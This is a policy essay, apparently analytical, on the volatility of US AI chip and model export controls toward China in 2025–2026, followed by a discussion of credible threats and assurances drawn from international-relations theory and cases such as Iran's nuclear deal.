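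Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The closest thing to an official reason came from Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair. He said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). This could refer to American policy, Chinese policy or both.

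The August quarterly report is more specific, but it explains why sales had been low until then, and it came out almost three months before the halt. In it, Nvidia said it could not offer a competitive data center chip in China that both governments would approve, and called itself "effectively foreclosed" from that market. It then sold more licensed chips to China in the following quarter than in any other since the program began, so these reasons cannot fully explain why it stopped in November.

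### The explanations from outside

Several news organizations linked the halt to Huang's departure. He had argued for the China sales for years, and he resigned amid allegations about his private life that had a Chinese connection. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported that the company's sales to China were under closer scrutiny as a result. Caixin observed that the new management was clearly more cautious about China. At about the same time, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

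This fits the timing of the announcement but may not fit the timing of the halt, because Kress did not say when the last chips shipped. If Nvidia stopped shipping in October, Huang was still in charge.

Other reports linked the halt to US policy. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) mentioned the halt alongside the tightening of US export controls. A day before the earnings call, the government had issued the remote-access rule, which covers data centers abroad that supply computing power to Chinese companies. The rule did not withdraw the H200 licenses, but the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Technopolis News suggests that Nvidia preferred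 to give up the China sales rather than keep testing US officials' patience. With that much revenue depending on how officials apply the new rule, giving up about $10 billion a year to keep their goodwill could make commercial sense. But this explanation is a guess about Nvidia's motive, and Kress said nothing to support it.

China's own restrictions are the simplest explanation for why Nvidia stopped sending chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. With hundreds of thousands of H200s already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more, especially as it had to pay a duty on each chip and could not reclaim the duty by exporting the chip. Nvidia would therefore have had reason to stop even if nobody in Washington or on its board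 had asked it to.

Another possible explanation for the end of sales is that Nvidia ran out of approved orders that Beijing would let in. The licenses covered limited amounts for named customers, and Nvidia has not said how much of its allowance the $2.4 billion used up.

### Who ended the arrangement?

Nvidia made the final decision to stop shipping. The US government had not withdrawn its permission. The January rule and the tariff were still in force, and reports described the halt as coming despite American approval. Officials may have privately pressured the company, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

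Beijing's restrictions probably did the most to make Nvidia's decision to stop selling easy. For most of 2026 they kept sales well below what Washington allowed, so Nvidia gave up only a small part of its revenue by leaving. Huang's exit and the new American rule may have determined the timing, but they would have mattered less if China had been buying freely. If Chinese companies had been able to import all the H200s in Hong Kong, the trade would have been worth many times $2.4 billion, and a new chief executive would have found it much harder to give up the sales.

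The end of the H200 sales is therefore weaker evidence about the reliability of US commitments than the H20 ban of April 2025. Washington continued to allow the sales for the ten months between the rule and the halt. The only basis for calling November 2026 another American reversal is the remote-access rule, which restricted something other than H200 sales.

The halt shows that the US permission gave Chinese companies little basis for planning ahead. A company that had passed the American checks and designed a data center around the H200 still depended on its own government to admit the chips and on Nvidia to keep sending them, and Trump's assurance to Xi could not bind either one.

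## How easily US chip policy can be changed

The executive branch can change most US chip policy quickly, because Congress has given it wide powers over exports and few procedures to follow when it uses them. For example, the government still permitted H200 sales when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, but it could have withdrawn that permission at any time. How long a policy lasts depends partly on its legal form, which determines who can change it and how long the change takes.

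### From a letter to a treaty

The Commerce Department can change policy fastest by writing to a single company. It can impose a license requirement with an "is-informed" letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025, and lift it with another. It does not have to publish either letter. A license is slightly more durable because it normally lasts four years, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice.

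A rule applies to everyone and must be published. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before a new rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from all three steps, and BIS relied on this exemption in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can issue a final rule, as it did for the H200, or an interim final rule, which can take effect just as quickly but invites comments afterwards. The Act also bars most of the lawsuits that companies usually bring against agency rules, though not constitutional challenges.

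The president can revoke a proclamation, such as the one behind the H200 tariff, with a signature, so it is legally no harder to reverse than a BIS rule. It may last longer, though, because the president makes the decision rather than an under secretary. Imposing a new Section 232 tariff takes more work than removing one because the Commerce Department must first investigate the imports.

To repeal a statute, both houses of Congress must pass a bill, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must override a veto. A treaty is the hardest of these tools to create, because two thirds of the Senate must consent, but it may be easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from some on their own, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 after giving six months'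 notice.

| Legal tool | Example | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | H20 license requirement, April 2025 | Commerce Department | The same day |
| License decision | H200 licenses, 2026 | BIS, with the other reviewing agencies | The same day |
| Rule without prior comment | H200 licensing rule, January 2026 | BIS, with a new rule; Congress | Days, once officials have a text |
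| Presidential proclamation | H200 tariff, January 2026 | The president; sometimes a court | The same day |
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Congress and the president, or two thirds of each house | Usually months or years |
| Treaty | None on AI chips | In practice the president, after giving notice | Often six months to a year |

Since October 2022, the US government has set its limits on chip sales to China by letter, license, rule or proclamation, none of which needs a vote in Congress.

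### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict AI models instead of chips. The letter required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day (Kahn, 2026).

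Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), so foreign users were without Fable 5 for about 19 days. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported that Australia had regained Fable but not Mythos, although Lutnick's letter covered both. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the requirement back.

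Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude from this episode that the United States can withdraw access to its best AI models within days, without notice and without regard to alliances. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Anthropic chose to make the shutdown worldwide, but that choice made a difference only to American users. Foreign users would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from Americans.

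The government's security concern was that the models could help with cyberattacks, and it lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to detect and address such risks. But ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with developers on releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but asked for a transparent process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

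### The Diffusion Rule

The government already had a general rule on AI models when it wrote to Anthropic, but had not been enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, widened the chip controls again. It set up a worldwide licensing system that treated countries according to how much the US government trusted them. It also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced AI models.

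The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. It took effect immediately, but BIS gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

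This reversal suggests that a partner should give little weight to a BIS rule issued in the last days of a presidency. It does not suggest that one administration kept changing its mind, because it is fairly normal for a new president to discard a predecessor's last-minute rule, and many of the governments affected by this one welcomed its end. The reversal also shows that published regulations can be a weak guide to current policy. In the year and a half between the announcement and the repeal, a company that read only the official text would have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

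### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to close a gap in the Entity List. The list names particular organizations, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies.

The rule lasted about six weeks. In November BIS suspended it for a year, and China suspended some of its own export controls. BIS's suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed a notice extending it, but only to January 10, 2027. BIS did not explain in the notice why it chose two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

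Because BIS suspended the rule instead of repealing it, the restrictions return automatically unless officials act. After a repeal, BIS would have to write a new rule to restore them. The suspension helps negotiators, who can offer each extension as a small concession and use each deadline as a threat, but it makes planning harder for businesses. A supplier can sell to a listed Chinese company's subsidiary in December 2026, but it does not know whether a delivery in February will need a license. Many such suppliers would presumably prefer a permanent rule, even a strict one, to a permission they have to check every two months.

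### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. Its engineers in Beijing could train a model on B300s in a Malaysian data center. The remote-access rule restricts this. BIS released it on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B300 about 56,000, so the threshold in numbers of chips is:

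12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s

Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious attempt to train one remotely. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips for European customers may need a license before it rents that much capacity to a Chinese customer. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

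Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The public can comment until January 19, but by then the rule will have been in force for two months.

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier data center deployments used by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable." BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that until the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers who would have needed a license to import the same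 chips.

If BIS relied on these assertions to treat earlier services as violations, it could penalize companies for following opinions that BIS itself had published. That would hurt American credibility more than the H20 ban did. Nvidia lost future sales under the ban, but officials did not suggest that its earlier sales had been illegal.

The rule also affects countries that are not adversaries of the United States. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in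 Malaysia without the license a Malaysian competitor would need. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or additional license requirements.

For a Malaysian company, this was the second reversal in two years. The Diffusion Rule would have limited its access to chips from May 2025. BIS dropped the rule just before the deadline, then imposed a new license requirement with three days' notice.

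The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the remote-access rule and ordered the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies and foreign governments normally discuss export controls with BIS, and its officials could give them a sincere assurance that another department then overrides.

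### What Congress is trying to fix in law

Chip policy would be harder to change if Congress wrote it into a statute. The most likely way to do this is through the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through this bill (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

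The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other "countries of concern." Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final bill left it out. The January 2026 H200 rule nonetheless includes a similar condition, that sales to China must not delay American orders. The office of Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, credits it with the rule's core principles. But because the condition is in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule and not a statute, BIS can remove it at any time without Congress.

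Banks then sponsored the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the House bill in December 2025, and the committee advanced it in January 2026 (W.Media, *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). In July 2026 senators moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their defense bill. Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In August conservative groups pressed House leaders to pass the three measures too (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

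Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to attaching the three chip measures to the defense bill. He first backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that the text of the combined bill could appear within days. Both houses still had to pass the bill, so none of the measures was law in early December 2026.

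| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China | Left out of the 2025 defense bill; not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to review licenses for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill; not yet law |
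| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China; give allies 150 days to align their controls | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill; not yet law |

### Firmer threats, weaker promises?

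The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first. BIS already presumes denial of export license applications for the B300, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents the bill as affirming Trump's own policy. But the act would remove the president's option to allow sales to China of any chip the ban covered. In August 2025, Trump talked about allowing a weakened Blackwell chip into China.

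This would make an American refusal more believable, because Beijing could not hope to talk the president out of it. But it would also give Washington less to bargain with over the strongest chips. A threat works in bargaining only if the other side can avoid the loss by complying, and even if China did everything Washington asked, the president could not let it buy a B300 until the ban expired or Congress changed the law.

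The effect on the H200 is harder to predict. The president could still offer the chip, but Congress would have 30 days to object to each license. The effect depends largely on what an objection requires. To block an arms sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale this way. If the chip review works similarly, it will probably delay sales more often than it stops them. A buyer might trust a license slightly more once it had passed the review, although BIS could still revoke it.

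Mast's House bill goes further and would terminate licenses that BIS has already granted for countries of concern, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. If the final text includes this provision, Chinese companies could lose their approval to receive H200s without having broken any condition. The loss would be small now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, but future buyers would learn that Congress can also cancel licenses.

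The AI OVERWATCH Act could make access to US chips more reliable for friendly countries. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a fast track for chip exports to allies and partners. The fast track is for trusted American companies, so an allied government would benefit mainly by hosting their data centers, and a local firm that wanted to own the chips would gain much less.

Even the ban would be temporary. If the bill became law in December 2026 with an 18-month ban, the ban would expire around June 2028, while Trump was still president, unless Congress extended it. At the December 3 hearing where senators questioned Jensen Huang, however, Scott said of chip sales to China that the door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

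Congress may make some refusals to allow sales to China last, but none of these bills would require the government to keep allowing any sale. The government could still withdraw any permission as easily as before.

### Is the policy volatile, or just getting tighter?

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend behind these changes, because BIS has progressively expanded its controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts." On this view, the H20 and H200 deals were brief exceptions, and buyers should have expected tighter limits to return.

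Every major change to US chip export controls up to January 2025 tightened them. In the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued both the Diffusion Rule and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which made chip factories check their customers more carefully.

Between April 2025 and November 2026, by contrast, the government made about seven large changes to its controls on chips and on Chinese buyers. Three tightened the controls: the H20 license requirement, the Affiliates Rule and the remote-access rule. Four loosened them: the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, the H20 licenses, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the H200 rule. The count depends on what one calls large, and the changes are not equally important, but it is hard to see a steady trend in them.

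By early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule had spent six weeks in force and almost 13 months suspended. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The H200 rule was still in force after almost 11 months.

Between January 2025 and late November 2026, the United States loosened its limits on the chips Chinese companies could own and tightened its limits on the chips they could rent. At the start of this period, a Chinese company could buy the H20 without a license and rent almost any chip abroad. By the end, it could apply for the much stronger H200, but it needed a license for a data center abroad with more than a few hundred of the best chips. Companies that did most of their training abroad were worse off.

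The evidence that US policy is steadily tightening is strongest for the most advanced chips. Despite Trump's remarks about a weakened Blackwell, the government has not permitted sales of the B300 to China, and Congress may soon ban them by statute. If it does, and the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, the looser policies of 2025 and 2026 may look like an interruption in a longer tightening. For now, policy is better described as volatile for chips a step below the best, like the H20 and H200, and for exports to countries like Malaysia.

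A Chinese developer has reason to avoid relying on American chips whether US export limits only tighten or sometimes loosen as well. If they only tighten, China gains nothing by making concessions to keep its access, but if they sometimes loosen, it may do better to refuse and wait a few months to see whether the US government eases them.

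## When threats and promises are believed

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat needs a matching assurance. A gunman who says "One more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot someone who stops. Without that promise, nobody has a reason to stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that later scholars studied threats but largely neglected the promises that go with them. They trace the neglect to the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other and so neither had much reason to fear an attack after giving in to a demand. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States has been able to hurt most other countries at little risk to itself, and those countries can no longer take its restraint for granted.

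A government's promise of restraint is harder to believe when it demands that others do something than when it demands that they refrain from something. A government that warns others not to cross its border is already leaving them alone, so they can see what they will get by complying. A government that wants another to change course often starts punishing it and promises to stop later. Schelling thought such promises were hard to make believable in advance, except perhaps through a long record of keeping one's word. An offer to lift an export ban in negotiations is a promise of this kind.

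### A model of the choice

If Washington threatens to cut off a country's access to American chips, the country's decision to comply or refuse depends on four numbers:

- t is the chance of losing access after refusing.
- s is the chance of losing access despite complying.
- L is how much the loss of access would hurt.
- c is the cost of doing what the other side demands.

Refusing costs t × L on average. Complying costs s × L on average, plus c. Compliance therefore pays when:

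(t − s) × L > c

If L is 10 and c is 3, complying is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing access by more than 0.3. The table shows three cases.

| | t | s | (t − s) × L | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, strong assurance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | Yes |
| Strong threat, weak assurance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | No |
| Weaker threat, weak assurance | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The strong threat is equally believable whether the assurance is strong or weak. But it fails when the assurance is weak, because a country that complied would probably lose its access anyway. When both the threat and the assurance are weak, the country's behavior hardly affects what happens to it. A policy that changes often for unrelated reasons could produce numbers like these, since countries that refuse may escape punishment and countries that comply may be punished anyway.

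A government whose threat is failing will be tempted to make it firmer or more painful, and this can work. If the threat becomes certain (t = 1) while s stays at 0.6, complying is worth 4, which is enough to make it worthwhile. Doubling the loss, L, to 20 has the same effect. But if t and s are equal, no loss is large enough to do this.

The model treats the decision as a single event, but a government may refuse a demand that would do it little harm so that it doesn't look like an easy target for the next one. It also treats the loss, L, as fixed, but a country that expects repeated threats can reduce it by finding another supplier. And t and s are beliefs, so Beijing and Abu Dhabi may assign them different values after the same American decision.

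### An experiment with 1,028 Americans

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested how power and past conduct affect these beliefs. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US citizens to imagine advising a president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China said it would harass US forces in the area if Washington refused, and that it looked forward to peaceful relations if Washington agreed.

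The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands, and that China had since either kept the agreement or pressured Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Participants first chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the cost. They then rated how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington agreed. These ratings correspond roughly to t and s. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and party.

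| | China is militarily superior | China kept its earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.45 | no clear effect |
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Power made China's threat more believable, but it also made China's assurance less believable, because a stronger China could more easily come back with another demand. On balance, power still helped China get its way, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues warn that this may not hold everywhere. Their typical participant thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for power to make the threat more convincing. If a target already believes the threat, more power may do little except make the assurance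 harder to believe.

A record of restraint made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not make the threat look weaker. So a government may be able to build a reputation for keeping its word without seeming weak.

The researchers also separately analyzed the 296 participants who were over 40 and had a college degree, as a rough substitute for policymakers. In this group, China's record reduced the willingness to resist by about 50% more than it did in the whole sample, and China's power had no clear effect. These estimates are much less precise because the group is so small.

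The experiment is good evidence that people think about how they will be treated after complying, but the effects are modest. Power, past conduct and all the personal characteristics together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how much participants believed China's assurance. Participants who read about the broken agreement also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied, which came close to giving them the conclusion. Every participant read about either a good record or a bad one, so the 13 percent difference between the two could come mostly from the harm done by a bad record.

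### The assurance dilemma

American threats fail more often than American power would suggest. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Pauly (2025) cites estimates that they have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Pauly thinks threats often fail because they come without assurances, while the usual explanation is that they were not believable or painful enough. Pauly finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

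Pauly argues that governments face an "assurance dilemma" because what they do to strengthen a threat tends to weaken the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. In the model, raising t also raises s. If a government makes its threat certain but raises s from 0.6 to 0.75 in the process, complying is worth only 2.5 and the threat still fails.

This can happen even when the government sincerely means to spare those who comply. To make sanctions hurt, a president may need Congress to write them into law and allies to join in, and afterwards cannot lift all of them alone. A government may also attach the same punishment to several demands. South Africa's white-minority government refused to sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s because, according to Pauly, its leaders believed they would still face sanctions over apartheid. Complying can also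 reveal something that provokes new demands. Saddam Hussein admitted only what he thought inspectors already knew about Iraq's past weapons programs.

To address these problems, Pauly suggests that a government can tie each demand to a separate punishment, restrain legislators or allies who might punish the other side even if it complies, and show the other side how much it already knows.

The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 resembles the chip controls more closely than most of Pauly's examples, because it also denied a rival an import it badly needed. Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration deliberately left Tokyo uncertain about US oil policy. When Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, Roosevelt added two more conditions. The ambassador offered further concessions the next day, and Washington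 rejected those too. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Pauly accepts that no theory of threats can fully explain the decisions of such a militaristic government, but if Japanese leaders considered giving way, they had little reason to think it would restore the oil supply.

### Iran, before and after the 2015 deal

Iran is a longer test because the United States threatened it over its nuclear program for many years, sometimes with believable assurances and sometimes without. The earliest result counts against Pauly's theory. In 2003, with American troops in neighboring Iraq, Iran halted its organized effort to build a nuclear weapon, although Washington had offered no assurance that Iran would be safe if it stopped. Pauly acknowledges this and points out that Iran continued some of the research in secret. The model also allows for this result, since a large enough L can make up for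 a weak assurance.

Iran then negotiated with France, Germany and Britain until 2005. The talks failed. Pauly thinks this was partly because the United States took no part and could have punished Iran whatever the Europeans agreed. The United States joined a new offer in 2006, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that "security assurances are not on the table." Iran refused that offer as well, even as the United Nations began to impose sanctions.

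By 2012 the sanctions were much harsher. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014. This time the Obama administration also worked on the assurance:

- It negotiated only about the nuclear program and agreed to lift only the sanctions related to it, leaving those over terrorism, missiles and human rights in place.
- It supported a law under which Congress could review the deal, but could block it over a presidential veto only with two thirds of each house.
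- It discouraged Israel from attacking Iran on its own, partly by withholding the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that such an attack would need.
- It did not insist that Iran confess to its past weapons research, which American intelligence already knew about.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to uninstall two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium. Pauly concludes that the agreement required both the pressure and the assurance. The timing fits this conclusion, but the oil embargo and the secret talks with Washington both began in 2012, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

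Iran knew that the American assurance was far from perfect. President Barack Obama did not have the votes in the Senate for a treaty, so the nuclear deal was an executive agreement that a later president could leave unilaterally. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators pointed this out to Iran's leaders in an open letter. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, warned his officials not to trust American promises. Iran agreed to the deal anyway, presumably because it thought the chance of sanctions relief was good enough, even if the relief might not last.

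In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and brought back the nuclear sanctions, although his administration had earlier certified that Iran was complying. Pauly treats what followed as close to a natural experiment. When Iran made its concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had fallen to just over one million barrels a day. By 2020 they were below half a million. If economic pressure were enough, Iran should have conceded again, and sooner. Instead it expanded its nuclear program, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent.

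This fits a collapse in the assurance, but US demands had also changed. The Trump administration made twelve, covering missiles and foreign policy as well as the nuclear program, and some of its officials seemed to want a new government in Tehran. In the model, both c and s had risen. Iran might have refused such demands even from a government that had never broken a promise.

The 2021 talks with Iran under President Joe Biden show the effect of the assurance a little more clearly, because both sides were trying to restore roughly the original deal. According to Pauly, they had settled most of the technical questions and the sanctions relief by the sixth round. Iran also wanted a written commitment that no future American government could scrap the deal, which a senior US official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." The talks broke off in June 2021.

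### Promises made before power shifts

Iran worried that a different president would break the promise. But even a leader who made a promise sincerely and stays in office may break it if keeping it is no longer in their interest. Fearon calls this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and uses it to explain why countries sometimes fight when both would prefer a peaceful bargain.

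Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate.

The problem is especially severe when power is about to shift. In a simple hypothetical case, two countries, Northland and Southland, divide 10 units of wealth a year for two years. Southland is stronger this year, but Northland will be much stronger next year.

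1. Southland could fight now at a cost of 3 and secure 7 units in each year. That would leave it with 14 − 3 = 11, and Northland with 6.
2. Northland offers a better deal. Southland can have all 10 units this year and 2 next year, a total of 12, and Northland will keep the other 8. Both would gain by avoiding the fight.
3. Next year, however, Northland will be strong enough to keep everything, and it will have no reason to hand over the 2 units.
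4. Southland can foresee this. Without the promised units, peace is worth 10 and fighting is worth 11, so it fights.

Nobody in this example lies or misunderstands anything. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the side that gains from it is certain to want to break its promise. A reputation for honesty does not solve the problem if Southland can learn from it only what Northland intends today. Cebul and colleagues suggest that a reputation might still help if the country that holds it values it enough. If Northland would lose more than 2 units in dealings with other countries by breaking its promise, it would have a reason to keep it.

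Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that the theory is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting would resolve the commitment problem. This gap is serious for a theory of war but matters less for trade, where a country that doubts a supplier's promises can protect itself by making the product at home.

Economic power can create a similar problem without any change in the military balance. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a dominant country has trouble credibly promising not to exploit its economic position, so a weaker country may hold back from investments that would make both richer. A Chinese company deciding whether to build its data centers around Nvidia's chips faces a mild version of this problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the commitment problem to a United States with a decisive lead in AI.

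### Does past conduct matter?

If other governments ignore how Washington behaved before, then breaking a promise does it little harm beyond the deal in question. Some political scientists think past behavior does matter little. Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Whether it backed down last time hardly matters to them. From 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. Press found that Western officials took his threats no less seriously afterward, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

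Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), thinks that reputations form unevenly, because people tend to attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances. If a rival stands firm, they see it as stubborn by nature, but if it backs down, they assume it had no choice and may well stand firm next time. Governments therefore can't rely on good conduct to earn them a good reputation.

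Press and Mercer were writing mainly about threats, and their arguments are less reassuring when applied to assurances. If Press is right that only power and interests count, a powerful country will struggle to reassure anyone, because its power makes its promises of restraint doubtful. It would have to change its incentives, for instance by giving others some way to retaliate. If Mercer is right, rivals will attribute a kept promise to circumstances and a broken one to character, so a government could easily damage its reputation and would find it very hard to repair.

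Critics of this skepticism reply that a government's past conduct is one of the main ways to learn its interests. Cebul and colleagues cite Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) for this argument, and it seems right. An official in Beijing who wants to know how much Washington cares about keeping chips out of China, compared with selling them, will naturally look at what it did with the H20. Press's distinction between interests and past conduct is therefore much less sharp than it first appears.

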